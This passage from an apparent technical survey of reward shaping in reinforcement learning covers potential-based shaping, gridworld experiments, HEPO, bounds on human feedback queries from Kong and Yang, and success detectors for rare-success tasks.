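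Even this perfect potential can be wasted if all Q-values start at zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) examined it in a 25 by 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With that starting value, the best action earns zero, so its value is still the same as an untried action's, and the agent may have to try the alternatives before the best one stands out. If the values start slightly below zero, the first good action immediately rises above the others.

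High starting values generally encourage exploration, because an action looks attractive until the agent has tried it. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but if they are high and actions have predictable results, it grows only polynomially. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also reports that, for agents that mostly take the best-looking action and occasionally a random one, efficiency depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potentials.

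### The same best policy can be harder to learn

The theorem covers which policies are best but not how soon the agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that good estimates of state values can reduce the experience an agent needs, but the proof is for a specially designed algorithm that uses those estimates to guide exploration.

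Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of different potentials in 160 training runs. Their agent crosses a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. In the other, a wall with a single gap replaces the lava. The agent has no memory and sees only the seven-by-seven or five-by-five area around it. One potential uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and another uses the length of the shortest open path. A further condition repeats the mistake from the bicycle example: it rewards the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal without penalizing it for moving away.

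The table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate throughout training. Each number is the mean of ten runs.

| Hint | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for approaching only | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

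The approach-only bonus ruined all 20 runs. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118 each time. The discounted total from repeating this is about 2.0, similar in scale to the return from reaching the goal.

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. The evidence is stronger for the small view than for the large one, where the difference from no shaping was barely significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential, which points across the lava instead of through the gap, had no detectable benefit. With the wall and the large view, the unshaped agent did so well that shaping had little room to improve it.

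Shaping also made the agents end up in lava more often at first. With the large view, 53.3 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5 percent without shaping. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it must also be 0 in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earns about 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping reward is the same whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, but the agent takes time to learn that it gets no success reward in the lava.

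Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage these deaths by lowering the potential of squares next to the lava. It didn't help, and 56.3 percent of early episodes still ended in lava. A lower potential reduces the reward for approaching the lava but increases the reward for stepping in, because the final potential stays at zero. If crashes during training matter, they should therefore be treated as part of the goal and given an ordinary penalty. With a distance potential like this one, the penalty would have to outweigh the shaping reward for crashing to deter an agent early in training.

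The worst result for a protected hint came from the wall task with the small view. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every unshaped run learned. When potentials are negative, standing still earns a small reward at each step, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. To test whether this caused the failures, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every potential except those of final states, so that standing still earned a negative reward. Two of ten runs still failed, which leaves the cause unknown. Müller and Kudenko had found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, so the benefit of adding one seems to vary with the task and the algorithm.

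These runs measured training steps, and a program judged every success. They still suggest an easy precaution for anyone who plans to use human verdicts. If a simulator can check some version of the task automatically, the designer can compare several potentials there before asking a person for verdicts.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a potential during training, but this can break the cancellation. Suppose hovering above the pad has a potential of 1 when the drone arrives, and the program raises it to 3 before the drone leaves. Without discounting, the drone gains 1 on arrival and loses 3 on departure.

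Bahrpeyma describes the remedy that Devlin and Kudenko published in 2012. The payment on arrival uses the potential that will apply at the next departure:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The drone then gains 3 when it arrives and loses 3 when it leaves. The sum again depends only on the starting and final potentials, and the final potential should still be zero.

Agents that reuse stored experience, as Reddy and colleagues' copilot did, lose the guarantee if they recompute the arrival potential of an old step but keep its old departure potential, because the two no longer match. They can safely recompute both with the newest potential, which amounts to ordinary shaping with that potential. However, the learner's Q-values then have to keep adjusting as the potential changes.

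*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a learned potential throughout training, with guidance from a model that interprets images and text. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about potentials that depend on the learner itself, such as its current value estimates, because the guarantee then applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner, and not directly to the original task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues in which using the agent's own value estimates as a potential helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

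### Advice that does not come as a potential

People often give advice about actions, such as "turn left here", rather than scores for states. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020) had a person mark actions and states in recorded video games as good or bad. They trained neural networks to predict these labels and added a reward derived from the predictions to the game's own reward. A reward for good actions need not be a change in some score of the state, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover it.

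Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any advice reward into a potential. Their method learns a number Φ(s, a) for each state and action, adjusting it until its discounted change from one step to the next equals the advice. Behboudian and colleagues later found a flaw in the method's apparent guarantee that advice would not change the task. The shaping lowers each action's Q-value by its own Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the action with the highest shaped Q-value may not be the best one. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

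Otherwise, the drone can go back to hovering. If the advice is worth 0.1 for each step of hovering, the method learns a potential whose changes add 0.1 to the reward at each of those steps. The agent again maximises the success bonus plus the hovering reward, so it hovers whenever the bonus is below 8.

Behboudian and colleagues suggested leaving the reward unchanged and letting the advice directly influence which action the agent picks, with this influence shrinking to zero over time. Bahrpeyma lists this method among those that recover the original solution in the long run. The guarantee is weaker than that of a potential because it does not cover the period when the advice still has influence.

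Another option is to add an arbitrary bonus to the reward and subtract it later. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode, corrected for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at the first step means subtracting about 0.12 at the twentieth. The agent gains nothing overall from collecting bonuses, so the best policy stays the same. This works only for tasks that end, and the schedule of subtractions can't depend on what the agent does later. Subtracting everything at the last step could also make landing look bad to an agent that has just begun to learn.

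A later method from the same group changes a bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look better than a good one. This can preserve more of the bonus's benefit in long, hard-to-explore tasks, but it relies on the agent's own estimates of the true reward, which are likely to be poor when success verdicts are rare.

### Adjusting the hints by their results

Designers don't always want a shaping term that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Gupta and colleagues observe that people rarely use potential-based shaping, which has this guarantee, and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may change the best policy. Lee and colleagues argue that the goal should be to improve the trained agent, not to preserve the best policy. They report that methods with this guarantee often do worse than training on the hand-made reward alone.

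That finding comes from benchmarks whose developers had put a lot of work into the hand-made rewards. If such a reward already leads reliably to success, a guarantee against its side effects adds little. The case for a guarantee is stronger when nobody has tested the reward, as in a new task that only a person can judge.

The alternatives to protection use the true reward to limit the hints' influence. They can be compared on the hovering drone example with a success bonus of 5. With the hints at full strength, hovering earns 10 and landing earns 5 + 2 = 7, so the agent maximizes its reward by hovering.

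One approach learns the weight of each automatic term. An inner loop trains the policy with the current weights, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the true return. If w is the weight on the hovering reward, hovering scores 10w and landing scores 5 + 2w, so landing scores higher when w is below 0.625. The outer loop can find such a weight only if the agent lands often enough for the true return to vary with w. It also has to measure the true return, which requires human verdicts each time if people judge success.

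Fading instead reduces the weights on a fixed schedule. This needs no measurement, and once the hints are gone, the agent is training on the original task. In the example, landing becomes the better choice when the weight falls below 0.625. But an agent that has spent its training hovering may never have seen a success by then, which would leave it with a sparse reward and a habit of not landing. Fading therefore depends on the hints bringing the agent close enough to success for it to learn from the verdicts. ASHA's one-step switch from dense rewards to verdicts worked because the practised skills were useful for the real tasks.

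A designer can also fade a potential by multiplying it by a shrinking weight. This preserves the cancellation as long as the program follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. Applying the weight to the finished shaping reward instead breaks the cancellation.

Another approach puts a limit on how much harm the hints can do. Lee and colleagues call their version Heuristic Enhanced Policy Optimization, or HEPO. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π and H(π) its return from the hints. HEPO trains a second policy, π_H, on the hints alone, and looks for a policy that solves

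maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The main policy may follow the hints as long as it does at least as well on the true task as π_H, which follows only the hints. At each step, the main policy trains on the sum of the hints and (1 + α) times the true reward. HEPO raises α when the main policy does worse than π_H on the true task, giving the true reward more weight, and lowers α when it does better.

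HEPO assumes that following the hints leads to some success, which is false for the hovering drone. The policy trained on hints alone hovers and never lands, so its true return is zero. HEPO's constraint requires a new policy to match or beat that return, so every policy meets it, including another one that hovers. Hovering scores 10 and landing scores 7, so HEPO's objective is higher for hovering.

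As Lee and colleagues describe it, an earlier method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), instead requires the policy to do at least as well as one trained on the true reward alone. Suppose the policy trained on the true reward alone lands one time in five, for a true return of 1. Hovering then violates the constraint, and the weight on success should rise until landing scores higher than hovering. In HEPO's formula, this would happen once α exceeded 0.6. But if the policy trained on success alone never lands either, this constraint also rules out nothing, in the very case where an agent most needs hints.

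Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that it made better use of the benchmarks' expert-written rewards than standard training did. They also asked non-experts to write rewards, and with HEPO some of these matched the performance of the expert-written ones. This could save people a lot of work designing rewards.

It is less clear that HEPO would save verdicts. A program computed the true reward in all these tasks. HEPO collects half of its attempts with the main policy and half with the policy that follows only the hints, and it uses the true reward on both halves. If a person were the judge, half of the verdicts would go to attempts by a policy that nobody intends to use, though the main policy would also learn from those attempts. A potential needs no comparison between two policies, because its guarantee comes from how the designer writes the term.

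## Estimating how many verdicts are needed

After choosing the automatic terms, a designer can roughly estimate how many verdicts training will need from two numbers: p, the fraction of episodes that succeed, and k, the number of successes the agent needs to learn the task. If a person judges every episode, training takes k/p verdicts on average. Ten successes take 10,000 verdicts when one episode in a thousand succeeds, and 50 when one in five does. At five seconds a verdict, that is about 14 hours of judging in the first case and about four minutes in the second.

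The number of verdicts needed can be well above the average. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, about one project in twenty would need more than 15,700 verdicts to get ten successes. A low rate is also hard to measure. If none of the first 300 episodes succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a learning agent succeeds more and more often. If p starts at 1 percent and doubles after every two successes, ten successes take about 390 verdicts instead of 1,000. The first two successes account for 200 of those, so a hint saves the most verdicts if it raises the success rate at the start of training.

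There is no general formula for k. ASHA, the gaze-controlled robot arm, needed few episodes with a person because it had practised in simulation first. An agent with no prior training may need thousands of successes. If a simulator can check success on some version of the task, the designer can train an agent there and count the successes it needs.

### The information in one verdict

Rare success also makes each verdict less informative. If 999 episodes in 1,000 fail, the agent can predict the verdict "failure" almost every time, and a verdict it could predict teaches it nothing. The standard measure of information is the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. For a success rate of p, the average verdict contains

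−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The third column of this table assumes that 5 percent of verdicts are wrong, whatever the true outcome.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Bits per verdict with 5% errors | Verdicts for ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.004 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.037 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 50 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 11 |

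A verdict at a 20 percent success rate is about 63 times as informative as one at 0.1 percent. Errors in the verdicts widen the gap, removing about a third of the information at 20 percent and two thirds at 0.1 percent. Above 50 percent, the information per verdict falls again because successes become predictable, though the agent learns more from each failure.

These figures are upper limits on what the agent can learn about the person's wishes, because some of the information in a verdict is about things a program could have measured. For example, when a drone misses the pad, the verdict "failure" contains no information about where its camera should have pointed.

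### A lock with ten switches

A combination lock shows how a progress signal changes the number of attempts an agent needs. The lock has ten up-or-down switches, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations opens it. In each attempt, the agent sets all ten switches and finds out whether the lock opens. If it chooses at random every time, it needs 1,024 attempts on average to open the lock.

Now suppose a program reports, after each attempt, how many switches were right before the first wrong one. The agent keeps those switches, flips the wrong one and tries again. This fixes one mistake per failed attempt, so the agent opens the lock within 11 attempts. A random first guess contains five mistakes on average, so it typically takes about six attempts.

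A program can give this signal only if it already has the combination. It could then check the lock itself without asking a person, so the enormous saving in human feedback is only apparent.

In a more realistic case, the program contains the correct settings for the first eight switches, and only a person can tell whether the last two are also right. The person still gives one verdict on the whole attempt. The table compares random attempts with attempts in which a progress signal guides the first eight switches and the agent sets the last two at random.

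| How the agent chooses | Which attempts the person judges | Average attempts | Average verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | All | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| At random | Those with the first eight right | 1,024 | 4 |
| With the progress signal | All | 8 | 8 |
| With the progress signal | Those with the first eight right | 8 | 4 |

Using the program as a filter cuts the verdicts from 1,024 to 4, even if the agent gets no progress signal. Adding the signal then cuts the attempts from 1,024 to 8 but leaves the verdicts at 4, because the person still has to settle two unknown switches. In a study that compared only the first and third rows, shaping would seem to have saved 1,016 verdicts, although a filter could have saved nearly all of them.

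The filter and the signal both depend on the program being right. If the program has one of its eight switches wrong, the person sees only attempts that can't succeed, and an agent that relies entirely on the signal never opens the lock. With potential-based shaping, opening the lock would remain the best policy, but the agent could still waste many attempts near the wrong combination.

### Where a saving can come from

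Automatic terms can reduce the number of verdicts needed by making success more frequent, leaving the person less to specify, or letting the agent practise without the person. Each relies on a different assumption.

More frequent success raises p and so lowers k/p. This works if the automatic reward terms lead the agent towards attempts the person would approve, and if a filter hasn't already removed the failures.

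The number of verdicts, k, falls when the person has less to specify. This assumes that the unknown part of the goal is simpler than the whole, and that the agent's model uses this fact. In the lock example, the agent has to know that only the last two switches are in question. If it treats all ten as unknown, it will use verdicts to relearn what the program could have supplied.

An agent can practice without the person in a simulator or an empty flight room, but what it learns there has to be useful once the person takes part. This can fail, as it did when Reddy and colleagues paired their noisy simulated pilot with a copilot that had trained alone.

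Two theoretical results give bounds for parts of this problem. One shows how an agent needs fewer episodes when it has good guesses about the value of states. The other gives an upper bound on the number of questions a person has to answer after the agent has explored alone.

### How good guesses reduce exploration

Gupta and colleagues argue that practitioners prefer shaped rewards to general exploration methods, which have better guarantees, because a shaped reward that gives a good hint lets the agent skip whole regions, while a general method may have to visit every state at least once. For example, if the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is on the left, a good hint lets it ignore the right half.

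The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return the agent can still get from each state s. The true value is V*(s). The estimate has to satisfy

V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

where β is a number of at least 1. With β = 1.5, the true value can't be more than one and a half times the estimate anywhere. Estimates that are too high meet the condition but don't help to rule anything out. Estimates that are too low can break it. If the designer gives a useful state an estimate of zero, no value of β is large enough.

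The algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, modifies an existing exploration method called UCBVI. Each episode goes as follows:

1. From its past experience, the agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried the action, so unfamiliar actions that lead to promising states get larger bonuses.
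3. It works backwards from the end of the episode to calculate a value for each state. Whenever a value exceeds βṼ(s), it lowers the value to that limit.
4. It follows the policy with the highest calculated values and records what happens.

The limit in step 3 lets the agent skip regions. Suppose the best plan from a junction is worth 0.9, and a side passage leads to a region where the designer's estimate is 0.4. With β = 1.5, nothing in that region can be worth more than 0.6. After a few visits, the agent's calculated value for the passage falls below 0.9, so the agent stops going there and never has to explore the states beyond.

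This takes longer when the guarantee is less precise. The bound on visits to a bad action grows with β²/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best value and the limit. In the example, Δ is 0.3. If β rises to 1.9, the limit rises to 0.76 and the gap shrinks to 0.14, so the bound becomes about seven times larger. If β is 2.5, the limit is 1.0, which is above the best value, so the estimate can no longer rule out the passage.

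The theorem concerns regret, which is the return the agent loses during training because it doesn't yet follow the best policy. If the best policy earns 0.9 per episode and the agent averages 0.6 over 100 episodes, its regret is 30. With high probability, the regret after T episodes is at most on the order of

H β Ṽ_max √(S_remain × A × T)

plus logarithmic factors and terms that grow only with the logarithm of T. H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimate, A is the number of actions, and S_remain is the number of states the estimates can't rule out. For ordinary UCBVI, the corresponding term contains all the states, and H² in place of HβṼ_max.

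For a fixed average loss per episode, the number of episodes given by this term is proportional to S_remain, so if the estimates rule out three quarters of the states, the agent needs about a quarter as many episodes. Replacing one factor of H with βṼ_max can matter even more. In a task with 300 steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, H is 300, while βṼ_max might be 1.5. Much of that improvement probably comes from knowing that an episode can't earn more than 1, which doesn't require a detailed hint.

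Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The version with both changes generally had the lowest regret, and limiting the values usually helped more than rescaling the bonuses. The benefit was much larger in a double corridor, where half of the maze was irrelevant, than in a single corridor, where all exploration led towards the goal. Values of β up to 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths reached the goal. When the estimates were fairly accurate, a version that chose among several values of β during training did about as well, so the designer doesn't need to know β in advance.

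The experimenters made the estimates in these tests by multiplying the true value of each state by a random factor. A designer who hasn't solved the task has to get estimates some other way, and may make errors that are much less evenly spread.

The result also doesn't measure how many human verdicts are needed, because the algorithm is given the reward function. Step 3 uses the reward of every action in every state to calculate values. If a person had to supply those rewards, the theorem would not limit the number of questions. The theorem does support the claim that hints can make success more frequent, which is one way to save verdicts.

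### Exploring first and asking later

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, directly count the questions asked of a person. Their agent first explores with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and no reward for the task. It records a large pool of states and actions this way, and no person has to be present.

The agent then selects items from the pool and asks the person whether each one is good or bad. It picks the item for which the predictions of two still-plausible models of the person's answers differ the most. This choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch. Finally, the agent fits a model to the answers, uses it to label the whole pool, and plans a policy from the recorded experience.

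The number of questions is at most on the order of

H × dim_R² / Δ²

up to logarithmic factors. H is again the number of steps in an episode, because the agent learns a separate reward function for each step. In this formula, Δ measures how reliable the person is.

The quantity dim_R measures how complicated the person's judgements could be. It is the larger of two numbers, the eluder dimension and the Kolmogorov dimension. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still surprise someone who knows all the earlier ones. The Kolmogorov dimension measures how quickly the number of distinguishable models grows as one looks at finer differences between them. If the judgement depends on a weighted sum of d known features, both numbers are at most proportional to d. For instance, if a person judges landings by position, speed and camera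 angle, a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate the three weights. If every state and action could have its own unrelated answer, dim_R would be roughly equal to the number of state-action combinations, and the bound would be of little use.

The designer has to choose the set of possible models in advance, and the person's true pattern of answers has to be among them. If people care about the sound of the propellers and no feature measures it, the guarantee doesn't apply.

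The noise model allows wrong answers. For each item z, the person says "good" with probability f(z), and the true reward is 1 if f(z) is above one half and 0 otherwise. This probability must differ from one half by more than Δ for every item. If the person is right at least 80 percent of the time on every item, Δ is about 0.3. If the person is right only 55 percent of the time on some unclear items, Δ is about 0.05, and the bound on the number of questions is 36 times larger.

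The model also assumes that answers are independent. Someone who misjudges a particular landing will probably misjudge it again, so asking twice may not help. Because the reward is defined as the person's usual answer, it also includes any mistakes they make consistently.

The number of questions doesn't depend on ε, the permitted gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, because the reward has only two values. If the true probability of "good" is 0.8 and the agent estimates it as 0.65, both numbers are above one half, so the agent still assigns the correct reward of 1. Once all estimates are within Δ of the truth, all the assigned rewards are correct, and more questions wouldn't change them.

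Standard methods observe a reward at every step, and Kong and Yang compare their result with a lower limit for such methods:

max(dim_R, dim_P)² / ε²

Here dim_P measures how complicated the environment's responses to actions are. These responses are often harder to learn than the reward. For example, a drone may have complicated aerodynamics when the person only wants it to face a chair. In the standard setting, the number of reward observations grows with the complexity of the aerodynamics and rises a hundredfold when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In Kong and Yang's setting, the number of questions does not grow with that complexity or rise a hundredfold for the same change in ε. The agent still has to learn the aerodynamics and needs many more episodes for a more accurate policy, but it can collect those episodes without asking anyone.

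The proofs cover environments with a limited number of states and some larger ones with a simple linear structure. Kong and Yang also ran simulations with 20 states, two steps per episode, five features and artificial answers. To get within 0.02 of the best return, their method needed about 70 questions, or about 200 when it picked items from the pool at random. To get within 0.01, it needed about 150 questions and 2,000 environment steps. More reliable answers also reduced the average loss, which after 100 questions was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02 and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1.

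The theoretical bound is too loose to predict how many questions this experiment needs. With H = 2, five features and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 25 / 0.0025 = 20,000 questions before constants and logarithms, but about 150 were enough. The bound is more useful for comparing designs. Halving the number of features should cut the questions to about a quarter, and so should doubling Δ by asking clearer questions.

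### From single actions to whole episodes

In Kong and Yang's method, a person judges one action in one state, whereas a success verdict covers a whole episode. The difference doesn't matter much if the last state shows whether the attempt succeeded, as it does when a drone has to land with its camera on the chair. The person can then judge recorded final states, and the agent has to learn a reward for only one step, which should remove the factor H. But the recorded states have to include some successful landings. Exploration that seeks out unfamiliar states may eventually produce them, though perhaps only after many crashes, which is a reason to explore in a simulator.

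Some verdicts depend on the whole path, such as whether a flight felt safe. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives only a good-or-bad label at the end of each episode. They assume that the labels follow a model with unknown parameters, and give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. This shows that an agent can learn from such verdicts, but the algorithm requires a person to judge every episode.

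A person could also give each episode one of several grades, an extension studied in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025). With five equally likely grades, each grade would contain 2.3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no verdict. The gain is largest when complete success is rare, because the person can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. It is smaller if people are inconsistent about the middle grades or take longer to choose a grade.

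### Is the unknown part simpler?

Under Kong and Yang's theorem, fewer questions are needed when the unknown reward is simpler, meaning that dim_R is lower. The two-part reward should lower dim_R, because a program computes some of the terms and leaves less for the person to explain. This is an inference, since the theorem does not show that known terms make the rest of the reward simpler.

The inference is sound in some cases. Suppose a full judgement of a drone flight depends on ten features, and a program can already score seven of them. If the person judges only the other three, the bound falls by a factor of (10/3)², or about 11. This requires a narrower question, such as "Is the camera facing the right object?", because the answer to "Was this a success?" also depends on the landing. Showing the person only flights with good landings has much the same effect.

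In other cases the remainder is more complicated than the whole. Suppose the person cares only about whether the camera faces the chair at the end, and the designer adds a penalty for distance from the pad. For the total to equal the person's true reward, the learned term must represent the camera angle and also cancel the distance penalty at every position, which is harder than learning the person's reward directly. Known terms make the remainder simpler when they are real parts of the goal. Hints that only guide the agent are safer to add as a potential than as terms in this sum.

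### A comparison at high and low success rates

The ablation in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* fits the k/p calculation well. An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. The video-generating models had to solve three kinds of puzzle: finding a path through a maze, joining pairs of coloured dots to fill a grid (FlowFree), and pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban). A reward for success alone raised the success rate on mazes but had almost no effect on FlowFree. It also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, for which there are no separate figures.

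The dense version gave partial credit. On FlowFree, for example, the reward combined scores for drawing valid paths, keeping the original dots in place, connecting colours and filling the grid. In Sokoban, half the reward was for placing boxes on their targets and half for obeying the rules of movement.

| Puzzle | Success before training | After training on success alone | After training on dense rewards | Verdicts for ten successes at the starting rate |
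|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 15 |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% | 417 |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | – | 6.1% | 345 |

The dense reward more than tripled the success rate on FlowFree but brought no advantage on mazes. The comparison is approximate because the dense run was one pass through the training data for all three puzzles, while the success-only run lasted a thousand steps.

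The difference comes from groups of attempts that all fail, because the model learns nothing from them when only success earns a reward. With 16 attempts per puzzle and a success rate of 2.4 percent, about 68 percent of groups fail entirely if every puzzle is equally hard, and more do if difficulty varies. At a success rate of 66 percent, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

Automatic checkers supplied every verdict, so the experiment didn't save any human feedback. The last column estimates how many verdicts would have been needed if people had done the judging. At the final FlowFree rate of 7.9 percent, ten successes would take about 127 verdicts instead of 417. However, the dense terms came from the full rules of each puzzle, and a program with those rules can judge a solution without a person. Partial credit for a task that only people can judge would probably be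 less accurate.

The same experiments show that the dense score can be a misleading measure of progress. Without a penalty that kept it close to its starting point, the model learned to fill in all the paths of a maze. This earned the maximum reward because it connected the start to the goal without touching the walls. A designer therefore has to check a sample of attempts for actual success to know whether shaping has raised p.

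### When shaping saves little

Shaping can save few verdicts if the agent already succeeds often. At the mazes' starting success rate, getting ten successes takes about 15 verdicts, and even perfect shaping couldn't reduce that below ten. The designer's effort is better put into shaping for a task with a success rate of 1 percent or less.

Shaping also helps little when success is rare because it depends on something only the person knows. A drone that flies perfectly but picks one of four objects at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so it needs about 40 verdicts to get ten successes, however good the distance term is.

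Where a program can filter out most failures, as in the lock example, shaping saves flights, electricity and worn propellers but few verdicts.

If people can barely tell good attempts from bad ones, the agent needs many verdicts on each kind of attempt, however quickly it learns to produce those attempts. Better camera angles or a more precise question may then help more than another reward term.

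Finally, the designer may already have many recorded attempts, including good ones. Kong and Yang show that their method of choosing questions also works on data collected in advance, with the same bound on the number of questions. The quality of the resulting policy then depends on how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. If they cover it well, the agent doesn't need a hint to find its first success, and a person only needs to spend time labeling a well-chosen part of the recordings.

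## Learning a success detector and choosing when to ask

In the calculations so far, a person judges every episode, or at least every episode that a program can't rule out. The alternative is to train a model, called a success detector, on some of the person's verdicts and use it to classify the remaining episodes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps, but its performance on all of them counts. For example, a drone whose pilot judges one flight in ten still has to land properly on the other nine. In one version, the rewards the agent sees are picked at random. In the version Amodei and colleagues find most interesting, the agent chooses which rewards to request, and tries to keep both the number of requests and the training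 time low.

The simplest approach is to ignore the unlabelled flights. If the pilot judges one in ten, the agent learns nothing from 900 of every 1,000 flights. Amodei and colleagues expect learning this way to be very slow, and hope for an agent that learns almost as quickly as if every episode had a label. As a first test, they propose showing the agent its reward on only a random 10 percent of episodes in simple tasks such as balancing a pole.

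Unlabelled flights still show how the drone responds to its controls, since that doesn't depend on the verdict. A model of the reward can also fill in the missing verdicts. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot's real reward is a person's detailed inspection. The robot might learn that the answer to "Is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result well, and later that a check for visible dirt is easier and nearly as good. It also has to learn when these substitutes stop being accurate.

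### From photographs to a reward

Training with a success detector usually follows a loop:

1. The person supplies examples of success, such as photographs taken by a drone that has landed facing the right object. They don't have to show how to get there.
2. A program trains the detector to tell these examples from failures. For each new state, the detector outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of success.
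3. The agent practises with a reward based on p, plus any automatic terms.
4. At intervals, the program picks a recorded state and asks the person whether it is a success.
5. The program adds the answer to the training data, retrains the detector and returns to step 3.

Designers can turn p into a reward by applying a threshold or taking its logarithm. *PAKT* (2026), which teaches robots by physically guiding them, uses a separate detector for each of four assembly tasks. The reward is 1 if p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so it is still sparse. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of p. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.1, this reward rises from −4.6 to −2.3, whereas a threshold of 0.85 would give 0 for both values. The logarithmic reward can therefore guide the agent before its first success, without a hand-written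 distance term.

This works only if p rises gradually, but a neural network's output can jump from near 0 to near 1. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output by training on blended images with blended labels. For example, a blend of 70 percent success photograph and 30 percent failure photograph gets the label 0.7. In simulation, blending improved results greatly on two tasks and worsened them slightly on a third.

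The logarithm of p is not a potential-based term, so it can change which policy is best. It is also never positive, so ending an episode early can increase the total reward. A drone that hovers for 100 steps with p at 0.1 receives about −230, while one that crashes after ten such steps receives about −23. Penalizing the crashed drone for the remaining steps would remove this advantage.

### A detector that is 95 percent accurate

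Like a person's mistakes, a detector's matter most when success is rare. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of successes (its sensitivity) and 95 percent of failures (its specificity). If 1 percent of episodes succeed, 10,000 episodes divide up like this:

| | Detector outputs "success" | Detector outputs "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
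| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 "success" outputs are correct, or about 16 percent. For half of them to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99 percent. But if 20 percent of episodes succeed, 83 percent of the "success" outputs are correct even with the original detector. Automatic terms that make success more common therefore make a detector's "success" outputs more reliable.

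A detector that is too inaccurate to serve as a reward can still save verdicts when used as a filter. If the person checks only the 590 episodes marked "success", they find 95 real successes, or about one for every six verdicts. Judging every episode would find one for every 100 verdicts.

The table assumes that the detector's error rate stays the same during training, but the agent's learning tends to raise it. Suppose the detector learned from photographs of a red chair and also gives high scores to a red curtain. At first, few flights end facing the curtain. If the curtain is easier to find than the chair, those flights earn rewards sooner, and the agent's policy shifts towards them. Eventually nearly every flight could end facing the curtain, and the detector would be wrong about nearly all of them, even though it was right about 95 percent of failures in its original test. To know how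 accurate the detector is, a designer has to test it on the current agent's flights.

### Using the agent's own attempts as failures

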